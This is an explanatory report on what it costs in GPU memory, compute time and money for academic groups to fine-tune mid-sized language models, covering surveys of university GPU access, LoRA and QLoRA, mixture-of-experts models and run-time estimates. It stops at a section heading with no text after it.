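# The cost of fine-tuning language models on academic budgets, and who can build capable models as costs fall

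## What is fine-tuning, and what computing power do academics have?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further, on a smaller set of data or tasks, so that it does a particular job better or behaves differently. A hospital research group might train a general model on a few thousand clinical notes, and a mathematics group might train one on problems with known answers. Few universities could pay to train a large model from scratch, but fine-tuning lets them start with a model whose expensive initial training another organisation has already paid for. The price of fine-tuning therefore affects who, besides a handful of companies, can build capable models.

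### The stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers also measure training data in tokens. The function contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, software feeds the model some text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, calculates which direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats the process. In this report, a mid-sized model has about 7 to 70 billion parameters.

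Developers first pretrain a model on trillions of tokens of general text, from web pages to program code. This produces a foundation model, a large model that is trained once and that people then adapt to many uses. At this stage it is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

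Everything after that counts as fine-tuning, which researchers also call post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. The training loop is the same as before, but it uses a curated set of examples instead of text from the web. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model attempts a task, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more probable. The checker might be a program that tests code or a second model that grades essays. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, often through supervised fine-tuning.

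A university can do all this on its own computers only if it has the model's parameters. Some developers publish them, and anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models. Others keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers. Gil and Jha (2024) point out that keeping parameters private limits what outsiders can study. Their report of a May 2024 workshop supported by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, adds that companies that release parameters tend to withhold the training data and the details of the method.

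*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on foundation models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. It found that researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models more than any others. It classified about 36% of the papers as work on post-training and 13% as work on pretraining. Most of the rest concerned inference, which means running a finished model.

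### Why fine-tuning costs so much less

Computing cost comes down to a count of arithmetic. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb gives the total for a training run:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out the corrections afterwards takes about four more operations.

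Training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many such operations at once. Two that come up often in this field are Nvidia's A100 (2020) and its faster H100 (2022), both built for data centres. An A100 can in principle do about 312 trillion FLOP a second. Real runs reach only a share of a chip's peak speed, called utilisation, and that share can be small. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed models with default settings in *$100K or 100 Days* and found that estimates assuming full speed were too optimistic by a factor of six. Researchers therefore tend to budget in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so four GPUs running for a day use 96 GPU-hours.

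Fine-tuning takes less computation than pretraining because it uses fewer tokens; the number of parameters stays the same. For example, the non-profit research group EleutherAI released Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, in 2023. Its pretraining used about 300 billion tokens, which by the rule required 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 50,000 example answers of 500 tokens each would use 25 million tokens and about 10¹⁸ FLOP, one twelve-thousandth as much computation. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that the pretraining would take 170 days on four A100s; at the same pace, one pass through the 50,000 examples would take about twenty minutes. Real projects go over their examples several times and usually need more than one run, but with any ordinary amount of repetition, fine-tuning would still use far less computation than pretraining. The difference is larger for newer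 models, because their developers pretrain on trillions of tokens.

Memory requirements do not shrink in the same way. The whole model still has to fit on the processors, however short the run, so a group needs a minimum amount of hardware even for an afternoon's work. According to Gil and Jha's report on the NSF workshop, a typical requirement for fine-tuning an existing foundation model, or just running one, "might be 4-8 H100s", while pretraining a large model takes hundreds of GPUs if not thousands. The report gives no calculation or model size for the 4-8 estimate, and it also mentions that researchers often fine-tune smaller foundation models on individual computers. The figure is probably best read as a judgement by workshop participants who run such projects about what lets a group work comfortably, and not as a minimum.

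### What academics can actually use

In April 2024, a month before the workshop, Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed academics about their computing power. They circulated a questionnaire for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack channels shared by researchers from different universities. Fifty people at 35 institutions in several countries answered, about 60% of them PhD students. They were asked what one person or one project could use, which was sensible because a department's total is a poor guide to what a student can get in the week before a conference deadline.

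The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with more resources could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The type of GPU also varied. Some respondents had desktop gaming cards (the RTX 3090, with 24 GB of memory, which resold for about $1,300 in September 2024), others had workstation cards (the A6000, with 48 GB, at $4,800), and the largest group had data-centre cards, typically A100s with 80 GB at $19,000 each. Only 10% had access to an H100. Four GPUs could therefore mean 96 GB of memory or 320 GB, a difference that can determine whether a method works for a mid-sized model.

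About 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing and relied on machines that their institution owned. Khandelwal and colleagues attribute this to price: in 2024 a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, against roughly $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon's cloud service for five years. The comparison somewhat understates the cost of owning, because GPUs also need fast networks, power, cooling and technical staff, which Gil and Jha call significant costs. Still, relying on institutional machines means that most academics wait for computing time and seldom pay for it directly. One respondent reported waits of up to two or three days, another said that they grew much longer around deadlines, and 41% could not run one job across several machines. Two thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower.

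The differences by region and type of institution are striking, but they rest on single remarks. A respondent in Oman said GPUs were hard to find in the Middle East. One in Switzerland expected a national initiative to bring 1,000 H100s to the country's universities, but the Brown group checked and found the number was 10,000. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. These answers show that access varies widely, but not how many people are at each end of the range.

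Even a random sample of fifty would leave a margin of about ten percentage points either side of the 85%, and this sample was not random. People in machine-learning circles on Twitter and Slack probably work at better-equipped places than the average academic, but people who are short of GPUs have more reason to answer a survey about them, and nobody knows which effect is larger. "Days" is also imprecise, since it was a tick-box option between "hours" and "weeks". *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), an article published in November 2026 for the Computing Community Consortium in the United States, still relied on the survey for its account of what computing power academics can use.

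### Other ways of counting

The best reason to accept the figure of four GPUs is that different counting methods have given similar results. Hao and colleagues supplemented their count of papers with a survey of 229 first authors, recruited through university mailing lists and social media, who answered for 312 papers. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs, and in each year about half or more used one to four. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, but a few enormous projects raised the mean to 46. Only the pretraining studies used significantly more GPUs than the others.

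Published GPU counts are probably a little low, though. When both a paper and its author gave a count, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported and 15% had used fewer. Some had run experiments that they left out of the paper. The survey also gives an idea of how long projects last, which the Brown survey did not cover. The median was 123 days, so a group with four GPUs "for days at a time" may get them repeatedly over about four months.

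In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted hardware details from 13,921 papers that appeared at three leading language-processing conferences from 2020 to 2025. Among the 2025 papers that state the number of GPUs, 35.9% used one or two, about half used three to eight, and 11.7% used nine or more. The researchers also multiplied the number of GPUs in each paper's largest set-up by the chip's peak speed. The median for 2025 was 1,248 trillion FLOP a second, equal to the combined peak speed of four A100s at 312 trillion each.

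In 2020 the same median was 91 trillion. The rated speed of the hardware used by the typical project in these proceedings therefore rose nearly fourteenfold in five years, mainly because chips improved and more projects used three to eight GPUs. H100s were in use by 2025 but had not displaced the A100. Only about half of the 2025 papers report both the chip and how many were used. The collection also includes papers from companies, which report more capacity than the rest, so the median for academics alone may be lower. In addition, the papers report the hardware that projects used, and people plan projects around the hardware they have.

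*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports an older survey whose results at first seem different, with 87.8% of participants having access to only 9.7% of the GPUs. Although published in 2023, the survey ran in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Lee and colleagues mailed it to members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society, and shared it on Twitter. They received 312 responses, of which 229 gave a number of GPUs. (Both numbers are, by coincidence, the same as in the survey by Hao and colleagues.) About a quarter of the participants worked in industry, and none were in Africa.

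The 87.8% figure reflects how many GPUs a few participants had, not a divide between academics and companies. Fifteen people, each with more than 100 GPUs and at least one with as many as 3,000, accounted for 85.6% of the total of about 11,200. The 87.8% of participants who shared 9.7% of the GPUs were about 201 of the 229 people surveyed, and they had about 1,090 GPUs, or five each. The typical participant in 2021 therefore already had about as many GPUs as the typical academic in 2024. Researchers at large companies did report more GPUs than the others, but the pairwise differences between job sectors were not statistically significant. Even then, a handful of GPUs was not always enough, and 57.4% of participants had been unable to run an experiment that mattered to one of their projects in the year before the survey.

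### Differences between institutions

The computing power available to academics depends heavily on where they work. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet et al., 2025) gives figures for eight universities and the national research agency CSIRO as of October 2024. Together they had 2,241 GPUs for more than 6,000 active users across all fields of research. The University of Queensland had 114 GPUs for 1,352 users, or about one for every twelve people. Swinburne University had 300 for 328 users, nearly one each, though most of the activity there was in astronomy. The University of Sydney's 108 GPUs were all V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Machines most commonly had four GPUs, which may partly explain why four turns up so often elsewhere, since a researcher who asks for one whole machine gets four.

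*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the large clusters of about fifty leading US universities with those of the national laboratories and industry. University capacity has been growing by about 18% a year, compared with 43% at the laboratories and 78% in industry. At those rates, a university's capacity doubles in about four years and a company's in about fourteen months. The comparison covers only installations with at least 100 GPUs or an equivalent threshold of speed, so it excludes the liberal arts college with its one desktop. At the top of the range, Texas A&M University was investing $45 million in a system with 760 H100-generation GPUs.

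Evidence on universities with fewer resources is patchier. *Cultivating Multidisciplinary AI Workforce Development on iTiger GPU Cluster* (2025) describes the area around Memphis, where many universities and community colleges have limited access to GPUs and the first medium-sized regional cluster opened only in 2024. Allen and Taufer compared spending on computing research at 146 American universities in the top tier for research activity. In the 2024 financial year, the median was $6.1 million in states that qualify for an NSF programme to build up research capacity, and $14.9 million in other states. These figures don't measure access to GPUs, but the universities in the first group seem unlikely to catch up on hardware with less than half the budget.

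### A working budget: 672 GPU-hours

A convenient yardstick for an academic budget is four data-centre GPUs for one week, or 672 GPU-hours. The number of GPUs comes from the middle of the surveys. The week is a choice, and falls between the "days" that the typical respondent in April 2024 could count on and the "weeks" available to those with more computing power. This budget is somewhat generous for a student who shares a busy cluster, more generous for anyone whose four GPUs are gaming cards, and modest for a well-equipped group.

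At peak speed, 672 hours on A100s provide about 7.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and H100s would provide roughly two and a half times as much. No real run reaches peak speed, but even at that speed the A100 total is a seventeenth of the compute used to pretrain Pythia-6.9B. It is also about 700 times the compute needed for the single pass over 50,000 examples worked out above. Most academic work with language models has to use an amount of compute between that of the single pass and that of the pretraining run.

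Based on the Australian inventory, if every GPU at the University of Queensland ran continuously on this work alone, each active user could have about one week-long allocation of 672 GPU-hours a year. At Swinburne, each could have about twelve. Many of those users never need a GPU, so people who fine-tune models can get more than an equal share. A four-month project may well use several of these allocations.

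## How much memory does fine-tuning need?

Memory limits which models a group can fine-tune, because a training run that does not fit in memory cannot start, while a slow one still finishes. A GPU works at full speed only on data in its own memory, and training has to store much more there than the model. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its weights take up 3 GB, yet researchers could not train it with standard software on a 32 GB GPU.

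### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Most of the memory holds a few numbers that the software keeps for every parameter. Rajbhandari and colleagues counted them for a common set-up, the Adam optimiser in mixed precision. An optimiser is the rule that turns errors into adjustments, starting from each parameter's gradient, a number that gives the direction and strength of the correction. Adam also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses these two "moment estimates" to set the size of each step. Mixed precision training does most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which GPUs process faster, but keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters because many adjustments are too small to register in 16 bits.

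A 16-bit number takes up 2 bytes and a 32-bit number takes up 4. Each parameter therefore needs:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for the master copy
- 8 bytes for the two moment estimates

The total is 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 GB, one with 32 billion needs 512 GB, and one with 70 billion needs 1,120 GB. The A100s and H100s in university clusters have at most 80 GB each.

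Other set-ups give similar or lower totals. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) also gives 16 bytes per parameter, but with everything in 32 bits and no separate master copy. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts full fine-tuning of a 65-billion-parameter model at more than 780 GB, or about 12 bytes per parameter. Some optimisers store the moment estimates in 8 bits each, which would reduce the 16 bytes to about 10. Even then, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 700 GB, more than the 640 GB on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs.

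The NSF workshop called four to eight H100s typical. By the 16-byte rule, four of these 80 GB GPUs could hold a model of at most 20 billion parameters during full fine-tuning, and eight could hold 40 billion. Four 24 GB gaming cards could hold at most 6 billion, which is fewer than the smallest mid-sized model has. The practical limits are lower because the rest of the training process also needs memory.

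### Activations, and splitting a model across GPUs

The rest is mostly activations, the intermediate results that each layer produces on the way to a prediction. The software keeps them until it has used them to work out the corrections. Their size depends on how much text the model processes at once. Rajbhandari and colleagues put GPT-2's activations at about 60 GB for batches of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each, compared with 24 GB for everything in the 16-byte count.

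Gradient checkpointing reduces activation memory by storing only some of the activations and recomputing the others when needed. In the GPT-2 example, it cuts that memory from 60 GB to about 8 GB but adds about 33% to the computation. The increase comes from repeating the prediction, which accounts for two of the six operations per parameter and token.

Long texts still take up a lot of memory. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each of the 32 layers passes on 4,096 numbers per token. Storing only those numbers, at 2 bytes each, takes about 260 KB per token, or roughly 1 GB for a text of 4,000 tokens. Leaving a margin is also wise. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw some runs on very large models crash with more than 30% of the memory free, because the free space was scattered in pieces too small to use.

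Adding GPUs does not always reduce the memory each one needs. In data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. This makes training faster, but an 8-billion-parameter model would still need 128 GB on every GPU. ZeRO divides the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's numbers among the GPUs, and each GPU fetches the parts it lacks when it needs them. With four GPUs, each needs 32 GB instead of 128 GB, but communication between them increases by about 50%. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, has its own version, called fully sharded data parallelism.

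GPUs communicate much faster within a server than between servers. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used an older splitting method to spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two servers, each GPU ran at less than 5% of its peak speed. Many of the academics in the Brown survey could use only one machine per job, so they are limited to what one server can hold. Software can also move some of the data to the server's ordinary memory, but the transfers can take up to half the training time.

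### LoRA

Running a model takes 2 bytes of memory per parameter. Full fine-tuning needs another 14 so that it can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of that extra memory by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. Hu, Shen and colleagues developed the method at Microsoft (*LoRA*, 2021).

Nearly all of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Where the original model has a matrix W with d rows and k columns, a model with LoRA uses

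W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank, which the user chooses. Training changes only B and A. Their product has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W, but it can contain at most r independent patterns of change. LoRA trains r(d + k) parameters for this matrix, compared with d × k in full fine-tuning. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 parameters out of 16.8 million, or about 0.8%.

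B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unmodified model. Most software also multiplies BA by a scaling factor. After training, the user can add BA to W permanently, and the result runs exactly as fast as the original. The user can instead keep the small matrices, known as an adapter, in a separate file. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues produced a 35 MB adapter, while a fully fine-tuned copy would have taken 350 GB.

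The fixed weights need only 2 bytes each, because they have no gradients or moment estimates. The full 16 bytes apply only to the adapter. Biderman and colleagues calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 15 GB with an adapter of 1% of its size, compared with 112 GB for full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues reported a drop from 1.2 TB to 350 GB for GPT-3. The 350 GB is simply its weights at 2 bytes each. (Their starting point is well below the 2.8 TB that the 16-byte rule gives, so they presumably stored less per parameter.)

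LoRA reduces activation memory much less. When Biderman and colleagues measured peak memory on a server with eight H100s, LoRA saved about 40% with small batches of text but only about 15% with large ones, because activations then took up most of the memory. Splitting the model across the GPUs had also already reduced the memory each one needed. Full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model split across eight GPUs takes only 14 GB on each. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB on each, more than an 80 GB card can hold, and LoRA reduces this to 19 GB. LoRA therefore helps most when people have few GPUs or large models.

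### Storing the model in 4 bits

Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA still takes 151 GB of memory, 140 GB of which holds the fixed weights. QLoRA, developed by Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington, stores each of those weights in about 4 bits instead of 16.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. The software divides the weights into blocks of 64, records the largest absolute value in each block as its scale, and replaces every weight with the nearest of 16 preset levels. The levels are closer together near zero because the weights of a trained model roughly follow a bell curve centered near zero. The scales add half a bit per weight, which compression reduces to about an eighth of a bit. The software converts weights back to 16 bits before using them in a calculation. The adapter stays in 16 bits, and training it seems to make up for the accuracy lost to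 rounding.

Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model this way in less than 48 GB, on one workstation card, and used it for a chatbot called Guanaco. The stored models were slightly larger than 4 bits per weight would suggest, at 5 GB for 7 billion parameters, 21 GB for 33 billion and 41 GB for 65 billion, probably because some parts stayed at higher precision. Fitting the 33-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB card required paged optimisers, which move the optimiser's data to the computer's ordinary memory when the card runs out. QLoRA has since spread well beyond computer science. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), for instance, applies it to predicting what proteins do.

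### Which hardware fits which model

The table below combines these figures, assuming an adapter with 1% as many parameters as the model, at 16 bytes per adapter parameter. The QLoRA storage sizes come from measurements by Dettmers and colleagues. The memory column leaves out activations, so the hardware column allows a little extra memory for them.

| Model size | Method | Memory before activations | Smallest hardware that fits |
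|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Full fine-tuning | 128 GB | Two 80 GB GPUs |
| 8 billion | LoRA | 17 GB | One 24 GB consumer card, with short texts |
| 8 billion | QLoRA | 7 GB | One 24 GB consumer card, with room to spare |
| 32 billion | Full fine-tuning | 512 GB | One server with eight 80 GB GPUs |
| 32 billion | LoRA | 69 GB | One 80 GB GPU, with short texts, or two 48 GB cards |
| 32 billion | QLoRA | 26 GB | One 48 GB workstation card |
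| 70 billion | Full fine-tuning | 1,120 GB | Two servers with eight 80 GB GPUs each |
| 70 billion | LoRA | 151 GB | Four 48 GB workstation cards |
| 70 billion | QLoRA | 55 GB | One 80 GB GPU |

A smaller adapter and paging can let a model fit on the next smaller class of card, as the 33-billion and 65-billion runs showed. The group with four gaming cards and 96 GB in total can use LoRA on a 32-billion-parameter model or QLoRA on a 70-billion-parameter one, but it cannot fully fine-tune even a 7-billion-parameter model. A group with four 80 GB cards can fully fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model and use LoRA on any model in the table.

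### Mixture-of-experts models

The table applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent open-weight models are mixtures of experts, in which part of each layer consists of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 30.5 billion parameters. In each layer, it has 128 experts and uses eight for each token. Only 3.3 billion parameters are used per token, so the model needs about as much computation as a 3-billion-parameter dense model.

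Fine-tuning a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters takes as much memory as fine-tuning any other model of that size, because all the experts have to be in memory. Each token may go to a different set of eight experts, and a batch of several thousand tokens will use nearly all of them. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning takes 488 GB, while the active parameters alone would take 53 GB.

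LoRA saves less memory here than with a dense model, because every expert has its own matrices and each of those needs an adapter. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study from the AI infrastructure company Baseten, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge put rank-64 adapters on all the experts in this model, which meant training 2.6 billion parameters. At 16 bytes each, these add about 41 GB to the 61 GB of fixed weights. For Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which also uses about 3 billion parameters per token, the adapters had 8.9 billion parameters and would need about 142 GB, more than it takes to fully fine-tune a dense 8-billion-parameter model. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) describes dividing the rank by the number of active experts. With eight active experts, that would reduce the 41 GB to about 6 GB.

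After fine-tuning, the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in the Baseten study did about as well as a dense model with 8.5 billion parameters. A group short of memory would therefore do better with the dense model, while one with plenty of memory and little time might prefer the mixture of experts.

### Does LoRA match full fine-tuning?

The early papers reported no loss in performance from training 1% of the parameters instead of all of them, though it would be surprising if this were always true. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on four families of models, including GPT-3. Dettmers and colleagues found that QLoRA matched full fine-tuning on models of up to 3 billion parameters. Above that size they mostly compared it with 16-bit LoRA, because full fine-tuning required more than one server. QLoRA averaged 53.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam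 in 57 subjects, and 16-bit LoRA averaged 53.0%. This is good evidence that 4-bit storage barely reduces performance, but LoRA itself may still reduce it on larger models. On the one 11-billion-parameter model in their tests, QLoRA scored 60.9, compared with a published 62.0 for full fine-tuning.

Biderman and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on harder material. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics. Some runs used about 100 million tokens of questions and answers, while others continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, separately for each method. With 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, and the best LoRA model solved 22.4%. The gap was wider in mathematics,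 where full fine-tuning scored 29.3% on a set of grade-school word problems and LoRA scored 20.3%.

When the training data consisted of questions and answers, LoRA's results depended on its rank. On code, ranks 16 and 64 reached 35.8% and 41.7% after four passes through the data, while rank 256 reached 49.8%, about the same as full fine-tuning at 49.7%. On mathematics, rank 256 came within a percentage point of full fine-tuning.

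*LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, reached a more favourable conclusion from a broader set of experiments. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on one dataset of instructions and one of worked reasoning, at ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate each time. They measured the loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct next tokens and is less noisy than a benchmark score. At high ranks, LoRA and full fine-tuning improved at the same rate. At low ranks, LoRA improved at the same rate at first but then fell behind, and it fell behind earlier at lower ranks.

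Schulman and colleagues also found that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning with large batches, at least on a 10,000-example subset of the reasoning data, and raising the rank did not help. Results also depend on which layers have adapters. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Adapters on the other layers, which hold most of the parameters, gave clearly better results for the same number of trained parameters.

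In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning, because each attempt yields a single score that carries about one bit of information. In one experiment, the model made 320,000 attempts at mathematics problems and so received about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3 million parameters. Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, reports the same result in its guide *LoRA Without Regret* for a 3-billion-parameter model trained for 500 steps.

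These results conflict less than they seem to. Schulman and colleagues suggest comparing the adapter's capacity, at about two bits per parameter, with the information in the data, which is at most about one bit per token. A rank 256 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 0.7 billion parameters and could store about 1.4 billion bits. Twenty billion tokens of code could contain fourteen times that, so LoRA's shortfall there is unsurprising. But the estimate doesn't explain the code experiment's result at rank 16, where the adapter had room for roughly 80 million bits, enough for the data's 73 million tokens, yet the model finished about 14 points below full fine-tuning. Capacity here means what a network can store after very long training, which is a poor guide to how fast it learns.

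High ranks also use up some of the memory that LoRA saves. The Hugging Face guide recommends rank 256 for supervised fine-tuning on datasets of ordinary size. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, an adapter of that rank needs about 11 GB, which brings the total to 27 GB. That is too much for a 24 GB card unless the fixed weights are stored in 4 bits.

The Baseten study is the most thorough of the 2026 comparisons. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned nine models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. In 72 matched comparisons, full fine-tuning always gave a loss at least as low as LoRA did, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss. The gap was smaller for larger models, and raising the rank beyond 64 made almost no difference. These results probably make LoRA look better than it is, because 5,000 examples is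 a small dataset and the 98% refers to loss, not to how well the models did the customers' tasks.

According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), early reports that LoRA equalled full fine-tuning often used the same data to choose the best version of a model and to score it. With separate data for choosing and scoring, and 10 to 20 repeats of each run, LoRA scored 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points lower than full fine-tuning on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

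Some disappointing results with LoRA may come from using the wrong learning rate. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning in experiments by Schulman and colleagues, and about 33 times in the Baseten study. A group that reuses its learning rate from full fine-tuning will undertrain the adapter. For every model Baseten tried, a rate of 0.001 worked nearly as well as one tuned for that model. A wrong learning rate cannot explain the gaps that Biderman and colleagues found, because they had tuned the rate.

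Better training methods may make low ranks more useful. *LoFT* (Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2026) argues that LoRA falls short of full fine-tuning partly because Adam's moment estimates differ from those that full fine-tuning would produce, and it presents a method that corrects for this. On common-sense questions, a 7-billion-parameter model did better with the new method at rank 4 than with ordinary LoRA at rank 16, according to *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026), an article by MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where several of the LoFT researchers work.

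### Side effects on the rest of the model

Fine-tuning on one task often makes a model worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. After Biderman and colleagues trained models on the code questions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 41.4% on tests of common sense and school science, while the LoRA model at rank 64 averaged 50.9%. This helps anyone who wants a specialised model that can still do other things, though the rank 64 model was also worse at programming than the fully fine-tuned one.

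LoRA and full fine-tuning can score equally on a new task and still produce different models. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the weight matrices before and after training. Any matrix can be broken down into directions of different strengths. Full fine-tuning left the strongest directions almost unchanged, while LoRA added strong new ones, called intruder dimensions, that had little in common with any of the originals. When the researchers weakened these after training, the model recovered much of its ability to predict general text and lost very little on the new task, so the intruder dimensions were apparently causing it to forget what it had learned before fine-tuning.

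The number of intruders depended on the settings. With some combinations of learning rate and scaling factor, a LoRA model nearly matched a fully fine-tuned one's accuracy on its task but forgot more. A group that tests only its own task would not notice the forgetting. The intruders also accumulated when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a model on several tasks in a row, and the LoRA models tended to forget more of the earlier tasks than the fully fine-tuned models.

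## How long does a run take, and what does it cost?

Once a model fits in memory, the length of a training run depends on the amount of arithmetic, the peak speed of the GPUs and the share of that speed the run achieves. The price is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by the hourly rent, and it is low for mid-sized models. At late-2026 rents, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens costs roughly $10 to $30.

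### Six operations per parameter, or four with LoRA

*Navigating the High Cost of AI Compute* (2023), from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes the rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, as fairly accurate. Four of the six operations per weight per token go into the corrections. Two of them pass the error back through the weight to the previous layer, and the other two compute the weight's gradient.

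LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, so they need no gradients of their own. The error still has to pass back through them, because the adapters in earlier layers depend on it. Each fixed weight therefore takes four operations per token instead of six:

LoRA training FLOP ≈ 4 × parameters × tokens

The adapter's weights take the full six operations, but an adapter with 1% as many parameters as the model raises the average only from 4 to 4.06. LoRA needs about two thirds as much computation as full fine-tuning, so it saves much less computation than memory. Gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by repeating the prediction, adds two operations to both methods. The totals become eight for full fine-tuning and six for LoRA, so LoRA then needs three quarters as much computation.

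The rule leaves out the computation that compares the tokens in a text with one another, which grows with the length of the text. For full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, this adds about 7% to the rule's estimate for texts of 4,000 tokens and about 50% for texts of 32,000. Most fine-tuning texts are short enough that it can be ignored.

### A standard job

The earlier example of 50,000 answers of 500 tokens each makes a useful standard job if training goes through the data four times, for a total of 100 million tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, full fine-tuning takes

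6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The H100 comes in two main versions. The one in eight-GPU servers peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP a second. The plug-in card peaks at about 756 trillion, which is roughly two and a half times the speed of an A100. At 40% utilisation, which a well-tuned run can achieve, the server version does about 396 trillion FLOP a second and finishes the job in 3.4 hours.

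Many runs are less efficient, such as the default-settings runs that Khandelwal and colleagues timed at about a sixth of peak speed. The table compares the two levels of efficiency for three model sizes, using the same 100 million tokens.

| Model size | Method | FLOP | H100-hours at 40% of peak | H100-hours at one sixth of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Full fine-tuning | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.4 | 8.1 |
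| 8 billion | LoRA | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| 32 billion | Full fine-tuning | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 13.5 | 32 |
| 32 billion | LoRA | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9.0 | 22 |
| 70 billion | Full fine-tuning | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 29 | 71 |
| 70 billion | LoRA | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | 20 | 47 |

Utilisation falls when small batches leave much of the chip idle. Software also often pads short texts with blank tokens to make them all the same length, which wastes computation on the blanks. GPUs also lose time waiting for data from one another. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model needs two servers, and if a slow connection between them cut utilisation to 5%, the run would take 236 hours instead of 29.

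These figures are in GPU-hours, so a run finishes sooner on several GPUs if the work divides evenly among them. Four A100s at 40% of peak speed would take 2.7 hours to fully fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model and about 16 hours to train a LoRA adapter for the 70-billion-parameter one. The working budget of 672 GPU-hours, or four A100s for a week, would cover about 63 of the full fine-tuning runs or 11 of the LoRA runs. At one sixth of peak speed, it would cover only four of the LoRA runs.

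### Checking the formula against a real run

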